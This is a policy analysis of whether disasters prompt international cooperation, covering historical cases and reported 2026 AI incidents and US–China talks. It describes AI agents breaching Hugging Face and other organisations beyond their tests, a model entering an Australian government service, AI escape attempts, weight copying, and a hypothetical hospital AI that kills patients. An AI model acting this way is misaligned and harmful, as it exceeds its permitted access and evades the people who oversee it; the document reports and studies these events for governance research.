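The Montreal Protocol made later agreements easier. HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs, do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. Wilkinson and colleagues report that an American-led draft agreement on HFCs was ready years before countries would accept it. Once there was political support in 2016, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment fairly quickly, without a disaster to prompt them.

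### Two lists of conditions

The Option Space concludes that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement if five conditions are in place:

- An established institution has the technical knowledge and diplomatic standing to bring governments together.
- The cause of the event is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments have compatible political interests.
- Somebody has already worked out a solution.

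In a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues identify four factors that shape the response to a crisis. The first is framing, meaning whether people see the event as an isolated failure or a shared threat. The second is authority, since officials or experts whom others accept as legitimate can act quickly, while contested leadership leads to delay. The third is whether governments have established pathways, such as legal powers and international forums, for turning decisions into action. The fourth is whether the important actors share enough incentives to keep the reforms going after the emergency.

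The table rates seven of the cases on the five conditions. The Option Space discusses some of these ratings, and the others are rough judgements based on the history above.

| Case | Prior institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Compatible interests | Ready solution | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
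| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Disputed | Non-binding |
| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Disputed | Late and incomplete |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Not for the hole | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Not applicable | None yet | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An institution already existed in all seven cases, so having one can't explain why only some led to agreements. It may still help a great deal, since none of these cases shows what would have happened without one. Three Mile Island had a clear cause but didn't lead to an agreement, while countries reached one in Montreal despite uncertainty about the ozone hole. The Ebola outbreak and COVID-19 caused harm across borders, but neither promptly led to a new treaty.

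Governments reached agreements in almost exactly the cases where their interests were compatible. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best evidence that their interests were compatible is often the agreement itself. To predict agreements this way, somebody would have to judge compatibility beforehand, for example from the positions governments took in earlier talks or from whether the main companies supported regulation.

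Having a solution ready before the disaster explains these cases nearly as well and is easier to check in advance. The IAEA's reporting guidelines were public in 1985, and the plan to negotiate an ozone protocol was public before the ozone hole was reported. In both cases, governments had also already done some of the bargaining. After COVID-19, by contrast, they still had to settle a basic dispute about who should benefit from shared pathogens.

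Two of Chatham House's factors, pathways and incentives, largely repeat conditions from the other list. Framing adds to that list. For example, governments treated Three Mile Island as an American problem, although many of them had reactors and could have seen it as a warning to them all. Authority explains emergency measures better than it explains treaties. Central banks could lend quickly in 2008 because people accepted their power to do so, but banning blinding lasers required no emergency powers.

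Neither list includes the cost of the agreement as a separate condition, though cost seems to explain the contrast between Chernobyl and Fukushima better than anything on the lists. After Chernobyl, governments quickly accepted duties to give warnings and arrange help, but almost 30 years later some still found requirements to improve old reactors too expensive. The Option Space describes its list as "a rough map of what might matter", which is about as much as so few cases can support.

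### The cases nobody remembers

A more basic problem is how these cases were selected. The Option Space chose well-documented, distinct events that are often mentioned in debates about AI and that led to different amounts of cooperation. This variety is better than studying only successes, but people usually mention a case in those debates because it involved a memorable disaster or a famous treaty. Dangers that led to neither a disaster nor an agreement are probably underrepresented, because there is little to write about them.

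An invented example shows how much this can distort the results. Suppose the world has faced 200 serious dangers:

| | Agreement | No agreement | Share with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dangers that caused a disaster | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 160 dangers that did not | 8 | 152 | 5% |

Suppose governments reach agreements after 10 of 40 disasters and in 8 of 160 cases without a disaster. A disaster makes an agreement five times as likely, but three-quarters of disasters still lead to none, and 8 of the 18 agreements come without one. Suppose also that a researcher has heard of all ten agreements that followed disasters, ten of the disasters that led to no agreement, two of the other agreements, and none of the 152 cases with neither a disaster nor an agreement. She will find that half of the disasters she knows about led to agreements and that 10 of the 12 agreements she knows about followed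 a disaster. She will overestimate both how often disasters lead to agreements and how necessary they are.

She also couldn't use her sample to compare the two rows. She knows of two dangers that caused no disaster, and both ended in agreement, so a disaster would appear to halve the chance of agreement. The table of real cases has the same flaw. Seven of its eight cases without a disaster ended in agreement, compared with four of the eight with a disaster, but only because few people study negotiations that never began.

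A single agreement reached without a disaster disproves the claim that a disaster is always necessary, even though selection bias affects these examples. Because of that bias, however, we cannot tell from them how much a disaster raises the chance of an agreement. To estimate that, researchers would have to list dangers before looking at what happened to them, perhaps from old expert warnings or government risk registers, and then count the disasters and agreements that followed.

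*OSINT BioGovernance Tool*, by Klycheva, James and colleagues, covers 21 biosecurity events from 1967 to 2026, many of them less famous than Chernobyl. In most cases, the response stalled after an institution had begun to investigate or consult experts but before anyone had issued a binding rule. This suggests that agreements are rarer than the well-known cases imply. But the evidence is weak, because the team assembled the data at a weekend hackathon, had little expertise in biosecurity, and used an AI model to generate the cases and help score them.

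## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change between states?

The AI incidents of 2026 are a fairer test than most of the historical cases because their effects are still unfolding, so nobody could have picked them for their outcome. They alarmed governments and drew heavy press coverage, but they did not cause mass casualties. If governments act together only after a disaster, these incidents should have changed little between states.

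The clearest change by early December was that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Neither government appears to have said publicly what would count as a serious incident or whether the channel was working.

### The incidents

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that agents it had been testing were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

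OpenAI identified the source within nine days of the first intrusion, whereas the United States and its allies took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya. But OpenAI was investigating its own agents. If it had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have spent much longer looking for a human attacker, perhaps a foreign one.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth case in September, according to Reuters. Worrying reports about Chinese systems came mostly from outsiders. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), a team with roots in California reported in October that it had detected a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that some agents had browsed the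 web in unintended ways, but that it had found no deliberate targeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that Chinese laboratories feared revealing anything that might hurt their reputation. The known incidents may therefore be mostly American partly because American companies disclose more.

One case involved a foreign government directly. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes did not report when the Australian government found out. Australian officials had to notice the intrusion themselves or wait for a foreign company to tell them, and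 a US–China channel would not have changed that.

### What governments did alone and together

Governments took most of their practical measures at home. In June, US President Donald Trump issued an executive order meant to give officials more insight into AI models before release, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Some Chinese companies deliberately reduced their models' hacking abilities, Khaleej Times reported.

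Also in June, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI. The warning came before the breach of Hugging Face, so the breach can't have prompted it. A joint warning is one of the less demanding responses governments can make, and these five allies already routinely shared intelligence.

The most disruptive events were a series of technology failures in November that hit American banks, airlines and government agencies. One halted air travel across the United States and disrupted more than 18,000 flights, while another affected hundreds of millions of Microsoft users around the world, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). The top US intelligence official said the failures were separate and caused by maintenance and technical changes,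 not a coordinated attack. Cybersecurity experts suspected that companies had been rushing to patch weaknesses that AI tools had found.

If the experts are right, the failures could count as AI incidents under the OECD's definition, which includes indirect harm. Other governments had no culprit to punish, and the main reported response came from the United States, where Trump replaced his national cyber director.

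The table separates national measures from steps that involved several states.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents and disclosures | Measures by one government | Joint steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | | | The US and China agree to hold talks on AI |
| June | An OpenAI model enters closed parts of an Australian government service | US order on seeing models before release | Five Eyes warning |
| July | OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, and Anthropic discloses three breaches | | China launches an AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries |
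| 20 September | | | The US proposes an alert system to China |
| 23 September | | | The UN Security Council hears from AI companies and scientists |
| 25–26 September | | | The US and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel |
| October | Researchers report agents linked to Tencent | | |
| 10 November | | The US sets out its plans for the dialogue | |
| 19 November | Technology failures in the preceding days | The US replaces its cyber director | Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, meet in Shenzhen |
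| 20 November | | Trump announces future "joint guardrails" with China | |

The Chinese organisation doesn't seem to have been a response to an incident. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI, and that no major Western democracy joined.

### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. Amodei proposed starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said OpenAI had slowed its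 development before and would do so again.

Other speakers accepted that AI was dangerous but worried about who would control the remedy. Pakistan's foreign minister wanted people to keep control of AI but warned against safety measures that denied technology to poorer countries. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought the bigger risk was that a few companies and countries would control AI. He said his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the team, so it used an open Chinese model.

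A briefing does not oblige anyone to act, and the United States can veto any Security Council measure. The day before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Yet his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just proposed an alert system to China.

### How the two governments agreed on a channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It achieved little, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). One problem, described in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, was that the United States sent mainly technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that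 humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI dialogue did not meet again for more than two years, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

The Trump administration initially showed little interest in reviving it. This changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two governments quietly discussed an emergency channel because both worried about Mythos, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue.

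By July, officials were planning US-China talks on AI for September, with Bessent leading the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. One consultant expected the two sides to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. After the summer's incidents, the US government decided to bring up AI-directed cyberattacks with China during Xi's visit, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

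On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reported that Bessent then announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency mentioned AI only in the last sentence of a short report on the trade talks, which appeared in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held one in Geneva.

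Trump and Xi met at the White House that same day, 24 September. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI must always remain under human control. The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel late the following night in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

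### Two descriptions of the agreement

China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described much the same arrangements, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points out, but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese ministry continued to write "AI".

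How each government saw the talks matters more than the difference in names. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the earlier dialogue mainly as a way to stabilise relations with the United States, as it had treated talks on climate change, while American officials wanted a specialised forum for managing risks. If this is still true, China could consider the new dialogue a success just for taking place, even if it produces no working emergency procedure.

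The Trump administration was careful to limit what it had agreed to. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and would not slow down. He was also "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, meaning he did not want to share much with China.

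### Bessent's speech and what remained unstated

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). They were also setting up a direct way to alert each other quickly to serious incidents involving their models. He warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. China's public summary did not mention testing or human judgment, EconoTimes reported.

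Bessent did not explain what would make an incident serious, a gap Berkowitz (2026) had already pointed out in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Bessent's description of the incidents had also changed, from those that could affect national security in September to serious ones involving a country's own models in November. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese model to attack American hospitals, China might have to give a warning under the November description because the model was Chinese. Under the September description, it might not see a threat to national security.

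EconoTimes also found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. Staffing matters because the finance ministry, the military and the cybersecurity agency would each know different things and have different powers. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) adds that Bessent did not say whether the channel was operating yet.

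An invented example shows why these details matter. Suppose American AI agents get into the network of a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials think at first that there is a 30% chance of a deliberate attack. They believe that Washington would send a warning after 90% of accidents, but also during 30% of real attacks, as a cover story. If a warning arrives, the chance that this is an attack becomes

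(0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5%

If no warning arrives, it becomes

(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 75%

The channel helps in the first case, but in the second it makes Chinese officials more suspicious, because they expected a warning. Washington might have been silent only because it did not know about the incident. OpenAI did not find out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, so a government relying on the company could not have warned anyone sooner. A channel without an agreed deadline or an agreed meaning for silence could therefore increase the risk of a misunderstanding. Chinese officials would also learn nothing from a warning if they thought Washington was just as likely to send one during an attack as after an accident.

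### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. Officials had left the details of the channel to be settled there. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the two sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but announced no major breakthrough. They still sounded far apart in public, as the title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates.

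The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". This was a notable change, because Trump had repeatedly argued that regulation would help China catch up. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent later told CNBC the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This would go beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but the two governments left it out of their written statements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military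 AI*.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date, and neither appears to have reported a separate session by early December. They may regard the conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, the exchange was part of an hour-long meeting in which the two presidents also had trade, Iran and energy to discuss, and the public learned nothing more from it about how the channel would work.

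Other US–China bodies met on known dates. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Its agriculture working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November (Anews, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). Global Times (2026) reported that military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air.

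Poor overall relations therefore can't fully explain the slow progress on AI. But the other bodies had easier subjects. Farm trade is familiar to both governments, and the naval talks take place under a 1998 agreement. New military arrangements were slow too. In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, but disagreements within the US administration had kept officials from finishing it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

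### What did not follow

The incidents did not lead to a binding agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without even a formal agreement on AI. Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen, and the three issued a joint declaration on reform of the United Nations, nuclear risks, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts, according to the Korea Times. Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

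No government appears to have imposed sanctions over the breaches either, which is unsurprising because the best-known cases were accidents at American companies. In November the United States tightened its controls on chips, including over Chinese companies' use of advanced processors in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. These moves were part of the two countries' technological rivalry, not a response to an incident.

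Governments also do not appear to have investigated jointly. OpenAI ran its own investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and two private research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. A joint inquiry by the United States and China would have needed access to OpenAI's internal records, the kind of openness Trump had ruled out. An inquiry by Australia and the United States would have been easier, since the two are allies and OpenAI is American.

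### Why did the two governments agree?

The summer's incidents probably made the channel more urgent and helped to define its purpose, but they did not give either government the idea. In May, two months before the breach of Hugging Face, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks, and the White House was already considering an emergency channel. Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited the growing number of incidents when she called for dialogue in early September, and The Next Web remarked that the planned US–China talks finally had a subject.

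Earlier diplomacy explains where the idea came from and the timing of the announcements, since the leaders had planned several meetings for 2026 and officials like to have something to announce at each. But diplomacy alone does not explain why the talks resumed, because the Geneva dialogue had lapsed and the new administration had been content to leave it that way. Mythos seems to have changed the administration's mind. It had shown a dangerous ability before it had done any known serious harm, so in the OECD's terms it was closer to a hazard than an incident.

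Laboratory leaders warned the Security Council three days after Bessent's proposal, so those warnings can't have caused it. Earlier warnings from leaders and staff may have added to the pressure, but the administration rejected much of what the leaders wanted. Amodei asked for verification and a global alert system, while Trump accepted a bilateral channel and ruled out slowing down. Anthropic probably had more influence by showing officials what Mythos could do than by asking for rules.

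The wish to avoid mistaking an AI incident for an attack by the other government best explains the form of the agreement. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, argued that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could convince the other that it was not attacking. Bessent described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings. A government with this worry needs a quick way to contact the other, but does not need to limit its own AI development. The worry was not new, but the Hugging Face incident had shown that hundreds of agents could attack a company without anyone ordering them to.

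It also helped that neither government had to give up much. A government can send a warning without revealing how its models work, and the channel is useful even if the two countries cooperate on nothing else. Chan added that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks.

The evidence suggests that Mythos and the summit calendar would probably have led to some kind of dialogue in 2026 even without the summer's breaches, but it is less certain that they would have led to an incident channel by September. The private records of the talks might settle this, but the public evidence consists mostly of dates and officials' own explanations.

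### Which version of the disaster claim fits

The events of 2026 count against the strongest version of the claim, that states respond jointly only after a disaster. The Five Eyes issued a shared warning, and two rivals agreed to set up a channel after a frightening demonstration and a series of breaches with no mass casualties.

A defender of the strongest version of the claim could reply that the two governments have so far promised only to be able to warn each other. Warning is the least demanding joint response, and nobody outside the governments knows whether they can do it yet.

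The claim that governments wait for a disaster is better supported if it covers only binding rules, since none followed the incidents of 2026. But less than five months passed between the breach of Hugging Face and early December, while the Montreal Protocol and the Incidents at Sea Agreement both took years to negotiate. It is therefore too early to treat the lack of an AI treaty as evidence that only a disaster could produce one. We also can't tell from 2026 whether a disaster would be enough to produce a treaty, because no disaster occurred.

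The events of 2026 best fit the modest version, in which an event speeds up what people had already prepared, although these were near misses and fairly small incidents. Officials had discussed a channel in May, the breaches gave them a reason to finish the discussion, and a summit gave them a deadline. They had not prepared any limits on development, and the incidents did not lead to any.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, expects governments to take the harder steps only after a disaster. He told VOA that deadly mistakes by military AI would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", although he wanted governments to work out the dangers before then. If, before an AI disaster, the United States and China agree on "joint guardrails" that slow down their own companies, they will prove his forecast wrong. The claim that governments wait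 for a disaster will then fail for difficult commitments as well as easy ones.

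## Would an AI disaster bring the right response in time?

Liao's forecast assumes that governments would learn the right lesson from a catastrophic error and still have time to act on it. People who work on AI safety disagree about both assumptions. Some expect an accident to convince governments that have ignored the danger to take it seriously. Others think governments would misunderstand the accident, get used to it or blame a rival. A third group thinks leaders could act before any accident if they understood how bad the first one might be.

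### Why a shock might help

Nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control, so a minister has to rely on experts to judge that risk, and the experts disagree. An accident with victims would give the minister a concrete example of harm to cite. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right that crises weaken vetoes, the accident would also make a new law harder to block.

Sudden attention to AI has changed policy even without a disaster. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and several governments set up AI safety institutes. But the international summit Britain held in 2023 produced only a non-binding declaration.

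*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes the kind of event that hopeful writers have in mind. If developers caught an AI system clearly subverting its security measures to escape, they would have evidence that it was capable and working against them. Milder misbehaviour would probably not convince people, and a case this clear might come too late.

An event that alarms AI researchers may not alarm officials. An official who heard that a model had copied its own weights might conclude that something odd had happened and the company had fixed it. They would probably react more strongly to an AI system that broke into a power grid or helped design a weapon.

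### Eight conditions for a useful warning shot

Researchers who want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI have set out eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event must be likely and come early enough to leave time for a response. It must be visceral, sudden, and surprising enough to change people's minds. People must accept that AI played an important part. The event must turn them against further AI development, and supporters in the right places must have a workable policy ready.

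A pandemic that somebody caused with the help of AI would be sudden and frightening, but governments coping with mass illness might have little attention left for AI while companies kept developing it. The cause would also be hard to prove. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and in this case they would have to show both where the disease came from and that AI had helped. The company that ran the model might not have kept the attacker's conversations, or might want to hide them. A careful attacker could divide the work among several accounts or use a model that no company monitors. Even with proof, governments might decide they needed more AI to design vaccines and detect outbreaks.

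Military uses of AI are unlikely to prompt the right response, mainly because armies benefit from them. Commanders have introduced AI gradually and partly in secret, so the public has no single moment to react to. Film of an armed robot confronting a crowd would shock people, but they might blame its manufacturer or the police instead of the companies that develop the most advanced AI. A sudden improvement in drone software might alarm defence officials, but they would probably respond by spending more on it.

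People would notice an attack that stopped their power, water or fuel. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut down its pipeline, which led to panic buying and fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression on anyone except security specialists.

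However, cyberattacks are already familiar and may get worse only gradually. People might also direct their anger at the hostile state behind an attack, or demand more AI for defence. In 2025, after hackers had used its Claude model in a spying campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities that helped the attackers were also crucial to defenders.

The table summarises the researchers' reasoning.

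| Event | In its favour | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Timing, proof of AI's role, backlash |
| AI in military command | Already happening | Secrecy, gradual change, backlash |
| Armed robots | Visceral | Gradual change, blame on the wrong companies, backlash |
| Much better drone software | Could come early | May look like normal progress, backlash |
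| Attack on infrastructure | Likely, visceral, and AI's role may be easy to detect | Familiarity, gradual change, backlash |

The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. An event would have to meet eight conditions, one of which is that it happens. If an event that has happened had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the other seven, it would meet them all only about 21% of the time. Five such events would have a 69% chance of including at least one that met all seven, but only if the fifth shocked people as much as the first.

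The researchers also count a response as a success only if it prevents superintelligence. If a pandemic led only to better monitoring of outbreaks, they would call that a failure, though a government worried mainly about engineered viruses could reasonably call it a success. They also left one of the most relevant events, an AI system that escapes on its own, for later work. OpenAI's agents came closer to such an escape in July 2026 than any event in the table.

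### Would people learn the right lesson?

Some critics think the idea of a warning shot is circular, because people say a warning shot would convince them of the danger but call an event a warning shot only if it convinces them. An event that does no serious harm is also easy to laugh at. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users, and many people found this funny because it could not carry out its threats. Anyone waiting for a warning shot can dismiss each such event as a bug that engineers will fix. The criticism is much weaker if people say in advance what would change their minds.

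Even an undeniable disaster might lead to a poor response. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses COVID-19 as an example. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Nobody could rule out that a leak had started the pandemic. Few scientists did the riskiest work, so a ban would have affected few people, but the work was still largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025. Soares had already made a similar argument in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), using the response to COVID-19 to argue that governments would also respond inadequately to a warning about AI.

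COVID-19 is only one case, and governments agreed to stricter reporting duties after SARS, which killed far fewer people. A forceful response can also be misdirected. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. If Anyone Builds It points out that some American officials had wanted to do this before the attacks. Politicians could similarly use a small AI accident to ban work on superintelligence, but only if they had prepared. The doubters therefore agree with the hopeful writers that a disaster mostly helps people who are ready for it.

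Engineers may not be ready to learn from an accident either. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA worked out the probable causes, and six of its seven later attempts to land astronauts on the moon succeeded. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI companies cannot learn from failures this way, because they retrain a misbehaving model without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. More optimistic writers reply that accidents would still give engineers real failures to study, as plane crashes do.

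### Could leaders act before the first accident?

Supporters of the third position think people compare AI with the wrong disasters. Politicians could wait for an oil spill or a reactor accident and then write better rules, because most of them would survive it. An AI system that escaped control might kill everyone the first time. Leaders who believed this would prepare for an AI disaster as governments prepare for a possible war, without waiting for an attack.

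These writers' main precedent is nuclear weapons, because governments understood the bomb's power before anyone had exploded one. But this understanding led the United States to build the bomb, partly because it feared Germany would do so first. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on terms, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Belief in a danger can therefore start an arms race as well as stop one. AI may be different if governments also fear losing control of their own systems.

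Public opinion may be less of an obstacle than this debate suggests. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judged invented proposals with varying features, to estimate how much each feature mattered. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, relied on public or private regulation, and operated nationally or internationally. They covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

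People in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI. They generally preferred safety to innovation, public regulation to self-regulation by companies, and international cooperation to national rules. But people can support a policy in a survey without letting it affect their vote. A disaster might therefore change how hard people press politicians for regulation more than it changes what they want. Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of officials.

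### Would people accept that AI was the cause?

Campaigners for a pause in AI development use a hypothetical case to show how confusing a disaster could be. In it, an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment decides that some patients would be better off dead, and several thousand die. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators connect the deaths, many people have settled on another cause or lost interest.

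Even when everyone knows an AI system was involved, they may blame the person who used it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the AI Risk Repository, which counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them, or 57%, to malicious actors. If a criminal uses a model to do harm, politicians can punish the criminal without restricting the model. The paper also warns that someone who wanted to keep an agreement on AI in force could cause incidents deliberately. That possibility would give sceptics a reason to suspect that a genuine accident was deliberate.

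*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* questions whether societies can still hear a warning as they once did, given the poor state of public information. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a more encouraging example, because OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. The cause of another incident may be much less clear if the developer denies responsibility or has lost its records.

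### Do people get used to small incidents?

RAND (2026), an American policy research organisation, says damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies and public services rely more on AI agents. Each incident could add to public concern, or people could come to see them as normal.

If the number of incidents starts at 100 a year and grows by 20% annually, it will reach about 249 after five years. But someone who compares each year only with the last will see a rise of only 20% each time. In a study of this problem for climate change, Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people saw more urgency in records of whether a lake had frozen each winter than in a curve of gradually rising temperatures. A clear line that an AI system either has or hasn't crossed might similarly attract more attention than a rising count of incidents.

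*If Anyone Builds It* predicts that people will get used to the warning signs. When AI systems try slightly harder to escape than they did before, it will no longer be news, and when an attempt succeeds it will be too late. The site calls this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. People can also take a near miss as proof that the safeguards work. NASA had found damaged seals on several space shuttles that returned safely, and it kept flying until a seal failed on *Challenger* in 1986, killing all seven crew members.

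The events of 2026 do not fit this prediction well so far. In August 2025, when AI systems had tried to escape only in contrived laboratory tests, the site called the response to earlier signs "a collective shrug". Governments paid much more attention a year later, after agents had attacked a real company. But a few months is too short a period to show whether they would react as strongly to the tenth such attack.

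False alarms could make habituation worse. Suppose that 100 incidents a year look worrying, but only two of them reveal a real danger of losing control. A careful group of experts raises the alarm for 90% of the real dangers and 10% of the rest. It will raise about 12 alarms a year, about ten of them false. Officials who judged the experts by this record might stop listening, even though the experts were very good at telling real dangers from the rest. If the experts spoke up only when they were certain, they would raise fewer false alarms but might miss a real danger.

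### Would harm come before people lost control?

A warning is useful only if people still have time to respond. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that they probably won't, because the harm AI causes would not grow in proportion to its intelligence. A system capable of taking over would not make the clumsy mistakes that let people stop it, so any disaster people survived would probably come from a much weaker system. AI companies could then say that a more intelligent system would have avoided the mistake, and use the disaster as a reason to develop AI faster.

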